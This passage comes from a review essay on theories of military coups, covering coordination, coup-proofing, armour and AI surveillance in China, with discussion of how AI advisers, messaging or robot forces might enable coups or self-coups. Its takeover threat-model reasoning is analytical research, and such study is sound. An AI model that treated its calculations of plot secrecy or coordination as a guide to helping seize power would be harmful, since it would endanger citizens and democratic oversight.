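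Commanders do not need perfect common knowledge. If the private messages had a 90 per cent chance of arriving, and each man expected the other to act on his, joining would be worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3. The shared AI adviser in Davidson and colleagues' scenario falls between a letter and a broadcast. Suppose an officer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that his colleague uses the same system, and a 70 per cent chance that a colleague who uses it will believe and follow its advice. The chance that the colleague joins is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, which is just too low for the officer to join. A small increase in trust in the system would reverse his decision.

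### Rank and the record of past coups

Singh tested his theory on a list of military coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) gives the list's totals as 471 attempts and 238 successes, or about 51 per cent. Like Powell and Thyne, Singh counts a coup as successful once the plotters have held power for a week. But his definition, quoted in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson 2016), requires some part of the army, police or security forces to take part, and a successful coup has to bring in a substantively different government.

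Singh divided the attempts by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle. Enlisted men, non-commissioned officers and junior officers up to captain lead coups from the bottom. Coups from the middle and bottom together account for 197 of the attempts. Orbach reports Singh's main finding that the chance of success rises with the leaders' rank.

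Singh explains this by how easily people at each level can create common knowledge. A general can call other senior commanders to a meeting. If nobody objects, they all see that nobody did, and they can pass the decision down the chain of command as an order. Colonels and majors have troops but no authority to summon the whole high command, so they depend more on a public broadcast. Privates and sergeants can rarely claim to speak for the army. Orbach adds that, in Singh's account, coups by middle-ranking and junior officers are also more likely to end in bloodshed.

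In their own list of 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, Albrecht and colleagues found that elite officers, the insiders, succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their 191 attempts, while combat officers, the outsiders, succeeded in 29 per cent of their 286. This supports Singh only indirectly, because the two groups differ in political position and not strictly in rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser, for example, was a colonel both when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. Albrecht and colleagues class the first as a combat officers' coup and the second as an elite coup, because by 1954 Nasser belonged to the ruling junta.

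Generals may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with expectations. In a review of *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) points out that higher rank may bring more military force. One answer is that colonels directly command the fighting units, so if force alone decided coups, they ought to do at least as well as generals. A general has more force only if colonels obey him, and whether they obey may depend on whether they expect other colonels to. But it may also depend on habit, discipline or personal loyalty, and the success rates cannot separate these explanations.

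Singh's other main statistical finding is that the results of a country's coups are linked over time. He told Democracy Paradox that an officer who remembers a successful coup will expect the next one to succeed, and will expect his colleagues to think so too. Such an officer also has less reason to fear that the coup will lead to a long civil war. Another possible explanation is that some states are always weak and repeatedly lose to plotters. Sutton notes that Singh's analysis allows for fixed effects, a technique that usually removes permanent differences between countries, but a weakness that lasted ten or twenty years could still produce the pattern.

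Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist at Rutgers University, doubts that officers draw such lessons from the past. In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, her review for The Strategy Bridge, she argues that officers could blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters, particularly if the army respects the new leader.

### Ghana and Moscow

Statistics on which coups succeeded give little direct evidence of what officers were thinking, so Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and studied seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 in detail. Officers told him they had chosen the side more likely to win partly out of self-interest and partly out of responsibility for their soldiers. Commanders did not want to lose men in a hopeless fight, which would help explain why coups usually cause few deaths.

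Interviews are an imperfect source for motives, as Singh admits. He told Democracy Paradox that some plotters had convinced him they acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, until he learned that they had begun plotting years earlier. The same caution should apply to officers who say they changed sides to prevent bloodshed. That explanation is more flattering than fear or ambition, and an officer who gives it years later may well believe it.

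The Ghanaian coup attempt of 1967 shows how hard it can be to interpret a single case. The plotters gained control of communications and created what Singh calls a "fog of coup", in which senior officers hesitated to oppose them. He treats their near-success as support for his theory. Rabinowitz points out that the attempt collapsed when loyal middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters. Both readings have some merit, because confusion seems to have kept the senior officers from resisting but did not stop the middle-ranking officers.

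Singh also includes the events of 1975, when Ghana's military ruler, Ignatius Acheampong, purged middle-ranking officers and concentrated power in his own hands. Rabinowitz thinks this was an odd choice, because dictators do such things routinely and scholars do not generally count them as coups. Her objection also limits what the theory can contribute to the argument about AI. If incumbents have the easiest route to an AI-enabled takeover, self-coups are the cases that matter most, and the Ghanaian case is a weak example of a self-coup.

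The Soviet coup of 1991 is a harder test, since the plotters' rank and strength both suggested that they would win. The senior military leadership supported them, and they had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. In Orbach's account of Singh's argument, Yeltsin's side spread the impression that the plotters were feeble old men without support and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but the plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey. They cancelled an attack on the parliament building at the last moment, and the coup soon collapsed.

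This is a serious difficulty for the view that the side with more weapons wins. It is less clear that false beliefs decided the outcome. The troops were unwilling to fire on civilians, possibly because they believed it was wrong, so the plotters may have been right to doubt them. In that case, Yeltsin's messages may have revealed the army's real preferences as much as they changed its expectations.

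### What formal models add

Expectations determine the outcome of the two-commander game, but the game does not explain where they come from. Several scholars have built mathematical models of how officers and citizens form these expectations.

Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, adds a regime's history to the coordination problem. His model has many officers, each of whom wants to join a coup only if others do. If the regime survives an early attempt, its relative strength becomes common knowledge. Officers may then stop plotting however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to do nothing. In the two-commander game, suppose a grievance raises the reward for joining a successful coup from 4 to 40. A commander who is certain that the other will refuse still gets −6 by joining and 0 by staying loyal. Little's model helps explain why new regimes are especially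 vulnerable, and why poor conditions may fail to predict coups against regimes that have survived their first years. The model also has equilibria in which later coups occur.

Protests can give officers the shared information they lack. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson 2014) models citizens who each know something about the government's weakness. A large protest combines their knowledge in a form that everyone can see, and members of the elite then react more strongly than the information alone would justify. An officer may have good private reasons to think the government is secure, but he knows that his colleagues have watched the same crowds and may be reconsidering. Free media should increase this effect, because they make it easier for everyone to learn how large the protest was. Casper and Tyson tested this prediction with historical records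 and found that protests were more strongly associated with coups in countries with free media. The Journalist's Resource summarises the related finding that mass protests raise the probability of a coup attempt. This evidence is mainly about whether elites attempt a coup, and some of the association may exist because crises cause both protests and plots.

*Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, by Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, explains why a ruler who fears a coup might allow some media freedom rather than silence the press. In the paper's model, citizens do not know whether the ruler is good or bad. They may protest to remove a bad ruler or, after a coup, to restore a good one. A ruler who faces no threat of a coup allows no media freedom, because citizens who know little tend not to protest against him. After a coup, however, he needs them to protest for his return, and an officer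 who expects such protests may decide not to act.

Whether free media help the ruler depends on how popular he already is. In one version of the model, an officer attempts a coup if citizens think the chance that the ruler is bad is above 30 per cent. Suppose they put it at 40 per cent. Without free media, the officer attempts a coup, and protesters restore the ruler only 10 per cent of the time. With completely free media, citizens learn whether the ruler is good or bad. A good ruler survives and a bad one falls, so before anyone knows which he is, his chance of survival is 60 per cent. If citizens instead put the chance that he is bad at 20 per cent, the officer would not attempt a coup even without free media, so the ruler would do better to keep the media closed. Boleslavsky and colleagues also consider an officer who knows more about the ruler than the public does. A coup then makes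 citizens think worse of the ruler, which gives him another reason to let the press inform them beforehand.

Boleslavsky and colleagues illustrate their argument with the Soviet Union. Most people learned that Nikita Khrushchev had lost power in 1964 only after his rivals had secured their position, while in 1991 a partly free press helped Mikhail Gorbachev's supporters start protesting the evening the coup began. Their explanation of 1991 therefore gives civilians a much larger part than Singh does, since he studies the soldiers and says little about the crowd. The difference arises partly because their model has a single officer who never has to win over the rest of the army.

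Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, put both sides' problems into one model. Opponents of a regime have to decide whether to rebel, and its supporters have to decide whether to defend it. The regime survives if:

*basic strength + weight of supporters × share who defend it > share of opponents who rebel*

If a regime has a basic strength of 0.3, its supporters have a weight of 0.5, and 80 per cent of them defend it, its total strength is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. It can then survive unless at least 70 per cent of its opponents rebel. If only 20 per cent of supporters defend it, its total strength falls to 0.4. Supporters who expect the regime to fall are less willing to defend it, which weakens it. Opponents notice this and become bolder. Threatening opponents and rewarding supporters can have similar effects, because each changes the behaviour of both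 groups.

Tyson and Smith also found that public information affects both groups equally, even if one has much better private information. A well-informed supporter may know that a gloomy news report is wrong, but he has to consider how less well-informed people will react to it. A ruler therefore cannot secure his supporters just by telling them privately that he is strong, because he also has to convince his opponents. Better public information does not always make events easier to predict. Once it is precise enough for everyone to coordinate on it, the model has more than one equilibrium, so an analyst could know exactly how strong a regime was and still not know whether people would defend it.

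These models show that Singh's reasoning is consistent and that small public signals could have large effects, but not how often this happens. Any model that assumes people care strongly about what others will do will give information an important role, so researchers still have to establish that officers in a real coup behave like the people in the model.

### Where reviewers disagree with Singh

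Orbach accepts much of the theory but thinks Singh tested it on too narrow a set of cases. Singh's cases start in 1950, which leaves out the many coups in Europe, China and Japan between the world wars and gives more weight to African and Latin American coups. Seven of the eight coups Singh studied in detail were in Ghana. Officers in a country with repeated coups know roughly how a coup unfolds and what usually happens to the losers, but officers elsewhere may lack that shared experience.

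Anderson also raises legitimacy, arguing that countries where bloodless coups are routine need a different analysis from a country like Chile, where Augusto Pinochet's coup broke with an established democratic tradition. This matters for any claim about AI and rich democracies, because the theory's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of state.

Orbach also disputes Singh's view that ideology and civilians hardly matter, using two coups he has studied. On 20 July 1944, the German plotters told other officers that the whole army had joined them, which at first influenced many who did not know whether Hitler was alive. But the plotters failed to capture the radio stations, and after Joseph Goebbels announced that Hitler had survived, even some of their supporters deserted. This fits Singh's theory well, but both sides had assumed from the start that German soldiers would not follow anyone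 against Hitler while he lived, because so many admired him. Once they knew he was alive, they could not believe any claim that the army had changed sides.

In Japan in February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, where they killed several political and military leaders. Senior officers disagreed about how to respond, and some undecided ones seemed to be moving towards the rebels. The emperor then ordered the army to suppress the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Support for the rebels collapsed. Singh could plausibly reply that the emperor's order worked as a public signal, because each officer now knew what the others would do. But the order had that effect because officers regarded the emperor as divine. A theory of expectations therefore has to include ideology, since whose announcements people trust depends on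 their shared beliefs.

The most direct objection comes from Rabinowitz, who points out that several coups, including the Turkish attempt of 2016, failed even though the plotters controlled national broadcasters. Singh answers that the quality of the message also matters. He cites Hugo Chávez's 1992 attempt in Venezuela, which had widespread support but failed, in his view, because the plotters broadcast a garbled message. Boleslavsky and colleagues attribute the same failure to the president's ability to address the country on television. Both explanations concern information, but if the second is right, a good message from the plotters might not have been enough.

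Singh's answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If a coup fails after a broadcast, a defender can say that the broadcast was unconvincing, and the main evidence for this may be that the coup failed. In a fairer test, researchers would ask people who did not know the outcomes to rate the broadcasts for clarity and credibility, and then check whether the higher-rated broadcasts tended to come from successful coups. The test would also have to account for what the government broadcast.

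Even a strong link between good messages and successful coups might not show that the messages caused the success. Rabinowitz suggests that plotters may be able to reach a microphone, and find people willing to believe them, only because the government has already lost its legitimacy. A popular government would be hard to overthrow whatever message the plotters broadcast. She thinks this may explain why several early attempts against Jerry Rawlings's military government in Ghana failed, and notes that Singh does not examine those attempts.

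Sutton questions the theory's central assumption, that officers on both sides care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and beliefs. Suppose one officer in the two-commander game is so committed to the government that joining a successful coup would be worth −5 to him instead of 4. His payoff from joining is then *p* − 6, which is lower than his payoff from staying loyal, −*p*, for every possible value of *p*. He stays loyal even if he is certain that the coup will succeed. A convincing announcement can move officers who are waiting to see who wins, but it won't move him, and a few officers like him in the right units may be enough to stop a coup, as they were in Ghana in 1967.

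## The view that force, organisation and loyalty decide coups

If a few committed officers in the right units can stop a coup, a ruler's safety depends on which units he keeps near the palace and who commands them. Many political scientists therefore use force, organisation and loyalty to explain coups. They ask who has troops in the capital, whether those troops answer to one commander or to several rivals, and what each force would lose under a new government.

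These scholars can accept that officers watch one another, because an officer judges which side his colleagues will join by looking at which side has the tanks, the arsenal and the president. Plotters can bluff for a few hours, but the bluff fails when a loyal unit attacks.

Plotters cannot capture a president with a message alone. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, recorded what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters who captured the leader were more likely to succeed. Plotters were less likely to capture a leader who had already created a presidential guard. Part of the link between capture and success may arise because stronger plotters are better at both. Singh's theory could also explain some of the effect, since a captured president cannot go on television to deny that he has fallen. But to capture him, plotters still need soldiers who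 can get past the guard.

In Bolivia in 2024, General Juan José Zúñiga tried to storm the presidential palace after losing his post as army commander. A Journal of Democracy article attributes his failure to a lack of support from other senior officers. Soldiers also respond to momentum, according to the article, but Zúñiga had little chance of creating any without commanders who would follow him.

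### Wanting a coup and being able to stage one

Scholars commonly divide the causes of coups into disposition and opportunity. Disposition is whether officers want to seize power, perhaps because they resent their pay, fear for the army's budget or think the government has lost its right to rule. Opportunity is whether they can, which depends on the troops they command, their access to the capital and their ability to organise undetected.

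The students at the London School of Economics found that the military's influence in government was the best predictor of coups in 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. It was more than six times as important to their model as the next variable, while economic growth, inflation and poverty predicted little on their own. They treat military influence as an opportunity, because an army that already shares power has the organisation to take the rest. The finding is suggestive, but military influence may predict coups without causing them, and some armies are influential because they have staged coups before.

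Rulers often spend money on the military to make it less disposed to attempt a coup. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) reports that most researchers find a lower risk of coups where military spending is higher. It also cites research on nineteenth-century Spain, where better pay for officers reduced the risk even without a larger total budget. But *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth, 2016) cites evidence that well-funded armies are more likely to succeed when they attempt a coup. High spending can also create a new grievance if officers come to expect a cut. They may stage a coup before it happens, and in a secretive dictatorship they may wrongly believe that a cut is coming.

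### The guardianship dilemma

Money is a risky form of protection because of what scholars call the guardianship dilemma: an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. A ruler who weakens his army to avoid a coup leaves himself exposed to rebels and foreign enemies.

Protecting a regime against coups can weaken its army in war. Sudduth writes that Saddam Hussein promoted Iraqi officers for loyalty, punished some competent ones, and restricted training and communication among commanders. His army then performed poorly in complex operations against Iran and in the Gulf War. North Vietnam's leaders, who had less fear of a coup, relaxed their political controls over the military. Sudduth also reports a statistical study by Pilster and Böhmelt of battles between 1965 and 1999. The more an attacking state had coup-proofed its forces compared with the defender, the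 more soldiers it lost for each defender it killed. Some rulers make up for this weakness with alliances or weapons of mass destruction.

The dilemma may be less severe than it looks. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) model disloyal officers who must overthrow the government and then defeat the enemy the army was supposed to fight. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup has a 60 per cent chance of success. If the new rulers then have a 90 per cent chance of beating a weak enemy, their chance of ending up in power is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent. If they have only a 40 per cent chance against a strong enemy, it falls to 24 per cent. A loyal army would face the same enemy without having to fight its own government first. A serious threat can therefore make an army more loyal just when the ruler needs to strengthen it.

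Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that an army can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by refusing to defend him against a popular uprising or rebellion. He also argues that the risk of a coup is not the main reason dictators fear competent armies. For a plotter with a small force of his own, an army that refuses to defend the ruler could be nearly as useful as one that joins the plot.

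### Rival forces and purges

Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* examines how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria made their regimes resistant to coups. They gave sensitive posts to people with special loyalties to them, built parallel armies, set up internal security agencies, and funded all of this adequately. They also encouraged technical expertise in the regular army. Quinlivan argues, in a passage that Choulis and colleagues quote, that skilled officers understand the military risks better and so are less likely to attempt a coup. If he is right, advice from a capable and honest AI might deter some plotters.

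But the three regimes had all survived, and a study of survivors cannot easily show why they survived. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, makes this criticism of much earlier work on counterbalancing, the practice of keeping separate armed forces that can resist the regular army. For her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. It records who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed. This let her distinguish forces that could plausibly stop a coup from those that existed only on paper, and compare rulers who fell with rulers who survived.

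De Bruin found that coups against rulers with counterweights were less likely to succeed, but that counterweights did not deter soldiers from trying. An attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new counterweight. Only new militias and intelligence services were clearly associated with more attempts, while presidential guards and militarised police were not. De Bruin thinks attempts increase because the army resents its new rival. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, she admits she cannot rule out that rulers create guards when they already sense danger.

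The table sets her results beside the earlier ones in Sudduth's review.

| Study | Measure | Coup attempts | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roessler (2011) | Purges of rival elites and their ethnic groups, in sub-Saharan Africa | Fewer | Not covered in the review |
| Powell (2012) | Size of paramilitary forces relative to the army | Fewer | Lower |
| Powell (2012) | Number of effective military organisations | No effect | No effect |
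| Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) | Counterbalancing | Fewest at a middling level | No effect |
| De Bruin | Armed forces outside military command | No deterrence, and more after a new force | Lower |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how counterbalancing is measured. A count of organisations gives the same weight to a ceremonial guard and a heavily armed one, while De Bruin's data distinguish them. In a review of her book hosted by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Gutmann writes that his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wanted her to show how her results on coup success would change with other measures, which would be a useful check.

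Even if all of De Bruin's findings are right, a new guard may not make a ruler much safer, because it can lead to more coup attempts even though a smaller share succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler faces a 10 per cent chance of an attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so his annual risk of losing power is 5 per cent. If a new guard raised the chance of an attempt to 14 per cent and cut the success rate to 30 per cent, the risk would fall to 4.2 per cent. If the guard cut the success rate only to 40 per cent, the risk would rise to 5.6 per cent. De Bruin also found that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

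Purges affect the balance of loyalty more directly. Sudduth explains that once a ruler has removed enough rivals and put followers in the important posts, the remaining critics are too weak to act. Reaching that point is difficult, because officers who see a purge coming have a strong reason to act first. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) considers the same problem for rulers who split up their security forces, and argues that success depends on timing.

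Scholars also disagree about how long coup-proofing protects rulers. Powell's 2012 dissertation concluded that it prevents coups, although it can leave dictators more exposed to insurgency. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, is more sceptical. It finds that coups there became less frequent as rulers learned to protect themselves, but that the underlying risk remained high however long a ruler stayed in office.

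### What happened when armies acquired more armour

Armoured vehicles offer a rare chance to see how a change in military technology affects coups. Choulis and colleagues measured each country's mechanization, the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers. An existing dataset covered the odd-numbered years from 1979 to 2001. They extended it to 2019 and filled in the even years by averaging. They compared mechanization with coup attempts, as defined by Powell and Thyne. Of the 6,153 country-years in their data, 155 (about 2.5 per cent) had at least one attempt.

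Before looking at the results, they worked out what effect armour should have under each of Singh's three pictures of a coup. If coups are battles, as Luttwak's handbook suggests, armour should encourage them, because it protects plotters and frightens their opponents. If coups are elections, armour might prevent them by keeping officers happy, which is why the political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their soldiers "toys". If coups are coordination games, armour could encourage them, because tanks outside the palace might make victory look certain, or prevent them, because the prospect of tanks fighting tanks might make everyone too cautious to begin.

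Choulis and colleagues found that the more mechanized an army was, the less often it attempted a coup. The predicted chance of an attempt in a given year was 3.5 per cent with no mechanization, 1.8 per cent at about three vehicles per 100 soldiers (three-quarters of country-years were at or below this level), and about 0.6 per cent at the highest level in the data. The association remained after they allowed for wealth, population, regime type, military spending and armed conflict. Mechanization made no difference to whether attempts succeeded.

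They explain the result mainly by the danger of failed coordination. A plotter can never be sure how many units will follow him, and a mistake is far bloodier when both sides have armour. In Afghanistan in 1990, a rebel tank brigade fought the armoured units of a paramilitary police force in the capital. Armour also makes surprise difficult, because tank units are usually based outside the city and large columns are easy to see and block. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, civilians blocked the gates of bases and kept many tanks from leaving. Infantry can move more quietly. In February 1936, Japanese rebels attacked a general's home two hours after their coup had begun, and the government still did not know about the coup.

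Bluffing is also harder, because senior officers generally know how many vehicles each unit has and can judge whether a group that claims to control the capital could hold it. This explanation combines the two schools, because weapons matter in it largely by affecting what officers expect to happen if they fight.

The data support the association between mechanization and coups better than the explanation for it. Choulis and colleagues inferred what officers feared rather than observing it. They relied partly on the finding that armour still mattered when they held spending constant, which suggests that armour does more than please officers. Mechanization also changes slowly, so much of the evidence comes from comparing different countries, and heavily armoured states may differ from others in unmeasured ways. The researchers tried many additional controls, including foreign threats and colonial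 history, and the association survived them all. But mechanization added little to forecasts. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it raised average accuracy from 0.817 to 0.822, and lowered accuracy in three of ten trials.

For automated forces, the study is mainly a reason not to assume that more powerful weapons mean more coups. If several commanders controlled robot units that could destroy one another, they might hesitate as tank commanders apparently do. But every tank in the data needed a crew, and crews can refuse orders. Officers might also worry less about a fight that destroyed only machines. They can count a rival's tanks, but they could not easily tell whose orders his software would follow, so bluffing would be easier and miscalculation more likely. Small autonomous weapons might also enter a city more easily than tanks. Choulis and colleagues had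 no data on which units held the vehicles, though they think most armies spread them widely. Their result is therefore a poor guide to an army whose robots all obey one person.

### What better plans and messages could add

If force and loyalty decide coups, AI that only gives advice or writes messages should help most plotters very little, because even an excellent plan would not replace military support. De Bruin made a similar point about human supporters in a 2020 interview with Hamilton College, where she teaches. She said that militias, street gangs and sympathetic local police would not be enough to keep President Trump in power after his election defeat, because a coup attempt usually needs the regular military.

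A rough calculation shows how much a rival guard limits the value of information. Suppose a coup succeeds only if the plotters' own troops obey (an 80 per cent chance), the presidential guard fails to stop them (20 per cent) and the rest of the army stays out (50 per cent), with each chance assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The coup's chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 8 per cent. If an AI-written announcement raises the chance that the rest of the army stays out to 90 per cent, the coup's chance rises to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 14.4 per cent, so it would still fail about six times in seven. If the plotters' own troops had only a 5 per cent chance of obeying, the coup's chance would be below 1 per cent even with the announcement.

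Singh's supporters could reasonably object that this calculation assumes the guard is unaffected by the announcement. Counterbalancing may work partly by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. Army commanders can meet without arousing suspicion, but the heads of separate forces rarely do, so plotters cannot quietly find out who would support them. If a guard commander also wants to be on the winning side, a convincing message might persuade him too. If the chance that the guard fails to stop the coup rose from 20 to 60 per cent, the coup's overall chance of success would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 43.2 per cent.

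De Bruin looked for evidence on this in sixteen coup attempts, four of which succeeded. As The Strategy Bridge describes her findings, resistance by the counterweight was a much more prominent reason for failure than difficulty in coordinating. Any new ruler is likely to disband a presidential guard because it threatens their rule, and its officers know this. Plotters may promise to keep the guard, but they would have good reason to break the promise once in power. A guard commander may therefore choose to fight even if he believes the coup is winning. He resembles the committed officer in the two-commander game, except that his loyalty comes from his organisation's interests and doesn't depend on love of the ruler.

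Sixteen cases are too few to settle the matter, and resistance and coordination are hard to separate within a single coup. For example, a guard commander who is certain he has already lost may prefer exile or a bargain to dying at his post. Most plausibly, rival forces raise the amount of persuasion a coup needs, sometimes beyond what plotters can achieve. If so, AI messages would be most useful against a divided army with no strong rival force, where plotters already have some of their best chances.

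The same research is relevant to Davidson and colleagues' proposal that armies buy AI from several independent developers. This is a form of counterbalancing, because one compromised supplier could not control every system. But rival human forces resist coups partly because a new ruler might abolish them. Robots from a rival company would have no such motive, so they might stand idle during a coup unless someone had designed them to defend the constitution.

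De Bruin limits her conclusions to traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has, and does not extend them to self-coups. This matters because counterweights usually answer to the head of state. A presidential guard that blocks a rebellious colonel does not protect against the president, who can use it against anyone who tries to enforce the law.

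## The case that AI strengthens rulers more than plotters

A head of state who commands a guard usually also controls the police, the intelligence services and the government's records. AI makes all of these more useful to him. He can buy AI openly, spend years improving it and order companies to hand over data, while plotters have to work in secret with whatever they can obtain. Some scholars of authoritarian rule therefore expect AI to help incumbents more than plotters.

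On this view, AI makes coups by people outside the ruler's inner circle harder, because he can discover plots sooner, and makes authoritarian consolidation easier, because he can keep the public, the press and his rivals from resisting. The evidence on consolidation is much better, since researchers can count protests and arrests but rarely learn about plots that never became coup attempts.

The claim about coups depends on how risky it is to recruit accomplices. In an invented example, suppose plotters have to approach 20 people, and each approach has a 2 per cent chance of reaching the authorities. The chance that the plot stays secret is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. If better monitoring raises the risk of each approach to 5 per cent, that chance falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. But if the plotters can use AI in place of some accomplices and need only eight approaches, it rises to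 about 66 per cent. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of accomplices plotters need, while people who think AI favours rulers expect it to make each accomplice riskier to recruit, and both could be right.

### How AI helps a ruler keep control

Dictators often know little about what their citizens think, because people who dislike the government have good reason to hide it. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, builds a theory on this problem that distinguishes radicals, who would organise a protest, from moderates, who might join one. A ruler who can identify the radicals can arrest them. Otherwise he has to co-opt the moderates, keeping them at home by giving everyone something they value, such as better public services.

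Suppose a ruler can spend 100 on better services, which would prevent unrest, or 20 on arrests, which would prevent it only if the police find the radicals in time. Unrest would cost the ruler 200. If the police have a 30 per cent chance of finding the radicals in time, the average cost of relying on arrests is 20 + 0.7 × 200 = 160, so services are cheaper. If surveillance raises the chance to 80 per cent, the average cost falls to 20 + 0.2 × 200 = 60, and arrests become cheaper. Citizens then face more repression and lose the services.

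Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. At that rate, a country of 30 million people would need about 450,000 spies, and few dictators could recruit that many and keep them loyal. Surveillance software takes far fewer people to run, and a government that cannot develop it can import it. The paper also reports that the Chinese company Huawei has supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian governments.

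Censorship has changed in the same way. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging service WeChat who sent a colleague a private joke about the conversation. The message disappeared from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it. Law writes that Chinese platforms once relied mainly on human reviewers, who could not keep up as the number of internet users passed a billion. AI now scans text, photographs and video as people post them, and human censors decide the doubtful cases.

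Governments also spread propaganda. Talgatova (2026) argues that censorship, bots, friendly influencers and control of media companies all distort the public's view of reality. AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, and even unpersuasive propaganda can help a government by burying accurate reports under so much other material that few people find them.

A ruler can prosecute opponents selectively by having AI search their tax returns, bank records and other files for offences. Xu (2022) describes how Chinese officials can restrict an opponent's access to services by lowering her score in the social credit system, which rates people's conduct. Local governments have used the system against journalists and protesters. These methods suit authoritarian consolidation because each penalty can look like ordinary administration.

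Surveillance can also discourage people the police never arrest. Xu found that digital monitoring and human informers both deterred political participation in China (summarised in Rutgers University, 2022). He expects digital monitoring to spread with little resistance because people find it less intrusive. But the deterrent may weaken with time. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people in China obey everyday rules more carefully when the state watches them, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider how likely punishment is.

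### Surveillance and unrest in China

Xu tested his theory on the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system that China's central government began funding in 2001. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to petition, the system alerted the local police, who stopped the journey.

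About 40 prefectures, which are administrative areas larger than counties, had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished it later. Xu compared how public security spending changed in the two groups. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that spending would have changed equally in both groups without the system. He found that spending rose 11.6 per cent more in counties that had it. But places that already repressed more might have installed it sooner. When he took account of each county's spending in the previous year, the estimate fell to 3.6 per cent. He treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds on the effect.

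Xu's data on political prisoners measure repression more directly than spending, which is an imperfect measure partly because a surveillance system itself costs money to run. In the second phase, the government installed networks of street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves that took effect in 2008, 2010 and 2012. The pilot counties then had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others, a large difference given that the average was 0.13. The result held when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where arrests were most common. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that the police might have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people might have learned to hide, but he could not test either explanation.

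As the other half of his theory predicts, welfare spending grew more slowly in counties that had completed the first phase, and counties with the new cameras had fewer hospital beds than the comparison would suggest. His study is mainly about databases and cameras, though, because the government added facial recognition and other AI to the system only later.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. They found 28,023 such contracts with police and other security agencies. One of these, in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

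Local authorities bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next three months rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The authorities also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol.

Since unrest leads to purchases of facial-recognition AI, places with more of this AI may have more unrest even if it works. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, local weather affected whether unrest also broke out in a given prefecture. The researchers estimated how much unrest the weather should have produced, then checked whether it produced less where the police already had more of the AI.

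An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. For example, if favourable weather would otherwise have led to eight extra incidents, it would have led to six. Where the police had bought both AI and cameras, the effect fell by at least half, but cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or more modern local governments.

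This is the best evidence that AI suppresses opposition, although it is not conclusive. The police could not control the weather, but they chose how much AI to buy, and prefectures with more AI may have changed in other ways. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result met only a fairly weak standard of statistical significance. The unrest data come from news reports, which censorship could distort, though the researchers found similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. They explicitly do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

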